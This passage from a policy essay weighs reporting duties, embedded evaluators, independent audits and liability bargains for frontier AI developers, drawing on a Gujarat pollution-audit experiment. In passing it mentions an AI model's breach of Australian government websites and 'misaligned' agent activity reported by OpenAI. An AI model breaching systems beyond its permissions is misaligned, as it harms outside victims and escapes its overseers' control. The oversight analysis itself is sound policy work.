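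A fixed reporting duty would also help whistleblowers. Most whistleblower laws for private employees cover reports of illegal conduct, and many AI dangers are not illegal. If failing to report a listed event broke the law, an employee could report the missed deadline without having to show that the model was dangerous.

### Auditors and embedded evaluators

Outside checkers could find breaches without waiting for an employee to risk reporting them, but most see only what the developer allows, as METR did when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says it does not take payment from AI companies for evaluations, although it has used free model access and computing credits. Britain's AI Security Institute is publicly funded but also tests unreleased models by agreement with their developers. In the United States, a June 2026 executive order asked developers to submit models for government review before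 release, but Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026), in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, note that this is formally voluntary.

In September 2026, Amodei and Altman promised that Anthropic and OpenAI would accept *embedded evaluators*, outside specialists working inside the company. Evaluators with access to raw logs could have seen the August record of the Australian breach. But a voluntary promise gives them no legal right to see such records, publish their findings or stay if the developer wants them to leave, and if the developer pays them, it can withdraw their funding.

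Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), an advocacy group, joined other organizations in asking the Senate for mandatory, independent audits, arguing that voluntary transparency reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow". A draft of the Great American AI Act would require two outside audits a year for the largest developers, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for violations. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act took its proposals for audits and transparency reports from that draft. At the maximum rate, the penalty for a notice 26 days late could reach $26 million, but the company would normally pay it rather than an individual.

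A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows that it matters who pays the auditor. Industrial plants there chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution. Esther Duflo and three colleagues reported in 2013 that these auditors systematically recorded emissions just below the legal limit when the true levels were usually higher. For some plants, the researchers had auditors assigned at random and paid from a central fund, and had a sample of their readings checked. The auditors then reported more truthfully, and the plants reduced their pollution. AI developers could similarly pay into a fund that a regulator would use to hire auditors.

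The Trump administration has considered an AI watchdog modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, according to Lau and colleagues' July roundup. US brokers fund that body through compulsory fees, so no broker can dismiss it.

Auditors would also need a sound method. Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that it had reviewed "hundreds of millions of transcripts" and found no similar breaches of the country's government websites. Suppose there were three breaches among 300 million transcripts. An auditor who checked a random sample of one million would miss all three about 99% of the time. A better test would be to plant 100 artificial breaches in the logs and see how many the company's search found. If the search found only 60, the company's assurance would be weak even if its staff were honest.

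### Objections to personal reporting duties

A fixed list could encourage box-ticking, because a developer could report every listed event on time and still release a dangerous model. Even so, a timely report can alert a victim or regulator to a problem. A regulator could also receive too many reports. If one in a million agent runs produced a listed event, a billion runs would produce 1,000 reports, and the regulator could easily miss the important ones. The shortest deadlines should therefore apply only to events that affect outsiders, and minor events should be grouped into regular summaries.

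Personal duties could also turn safety staff into scapegoats. A company might make its head of safety responsible for notices she cannot send without the chief executive's approval, then blame her when one is late. The law should let the responsible officer notify the authorities without anyone's permission, and require anyone who overrules her to do so in writing. Retaliation would still be hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her objection and accused her of sex discrimination, which she denies.

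Cautious people may refuse to be the named reporting officer, leaving the job to someone who worries less. A duty to report on time should deter them less than responsibility for a model's safety would, because a careful officer can usually meet a deadline. If an officer resigns because colleagues hide events from her, her resignation is a useful warning to the regulator. The law could require developers to tell the regulator when a named officer leaves, and allow her to explain why. US listed companies must already disclose a change of auditor and any recent disagreements with the old one.

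Reports could also reveal security-sensitive details. The Australian portal was still online and vulnerable in August, so publicizing the weakness by August 15 would have helped other hackers. The 72-hour notice should therefore be confidential, with a public summary after the victim has fixed the problem. OpenAI generally withholds the names of affected organizations when necessary to protect them, according to MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity*.

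A developer and an embarrassed victim may both want confidentiality. A Services Australia official wrote that he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach without mutual agreement. A deadline for the public summary, such as 90 days after the notice, would prevent the two parties from keeping a breach secret indefinitely.

### Audits in exchange for protection from lawsuits

A law could reward companies for accepting outside checks rather than threaten executives with personal liability. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that the government authorize several private bodies to certify frontier developers that meet a heightened standard of care. Participation would be voluntary, and certified developers would gain protection from injury and property claims over customers' misuse of their models.

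Ball argues that a central regulator would adapt too slowly and that competing bodies could try different methods. Competition could also lead developers to choose the most lenient certifier, as polluters could in Gujarat. Ball includes safeguards against this. Assigning certifiers at random would protect against it better, but would remove much of the competition he wants.

Kierans and colleagues describe the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which caps US nuclear operators' liability for radiation damage at the maximum insurance available to the industry. Victims can expect quick compensation, but the public bears the risk of damage above the cap. Under Ball's proposal, by contrast, people harmed by a customer's misuse could lose their claim against a certified developer altogether and have to pursue the customer, who may have no money.

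Some lawmakers instead want to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, as in a draft House bill described in Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. The two approaches could be combined, because protection from lawsuits is worth more to a developer that faces a serious risk of losing in court.

For safety misreporting, the main weakness of these bargains is that they reward the company rather than the person who decides what to tell the certifier. A developer that lied to obtain certification should lose its protection, but that loss would fall mostly on shareholders. An executive would have a personal reason to be truthful only if lying to the certifier were itself an offense. Congress could make it one by treating a statement to an authorized certifier as a statement to a federal agency.
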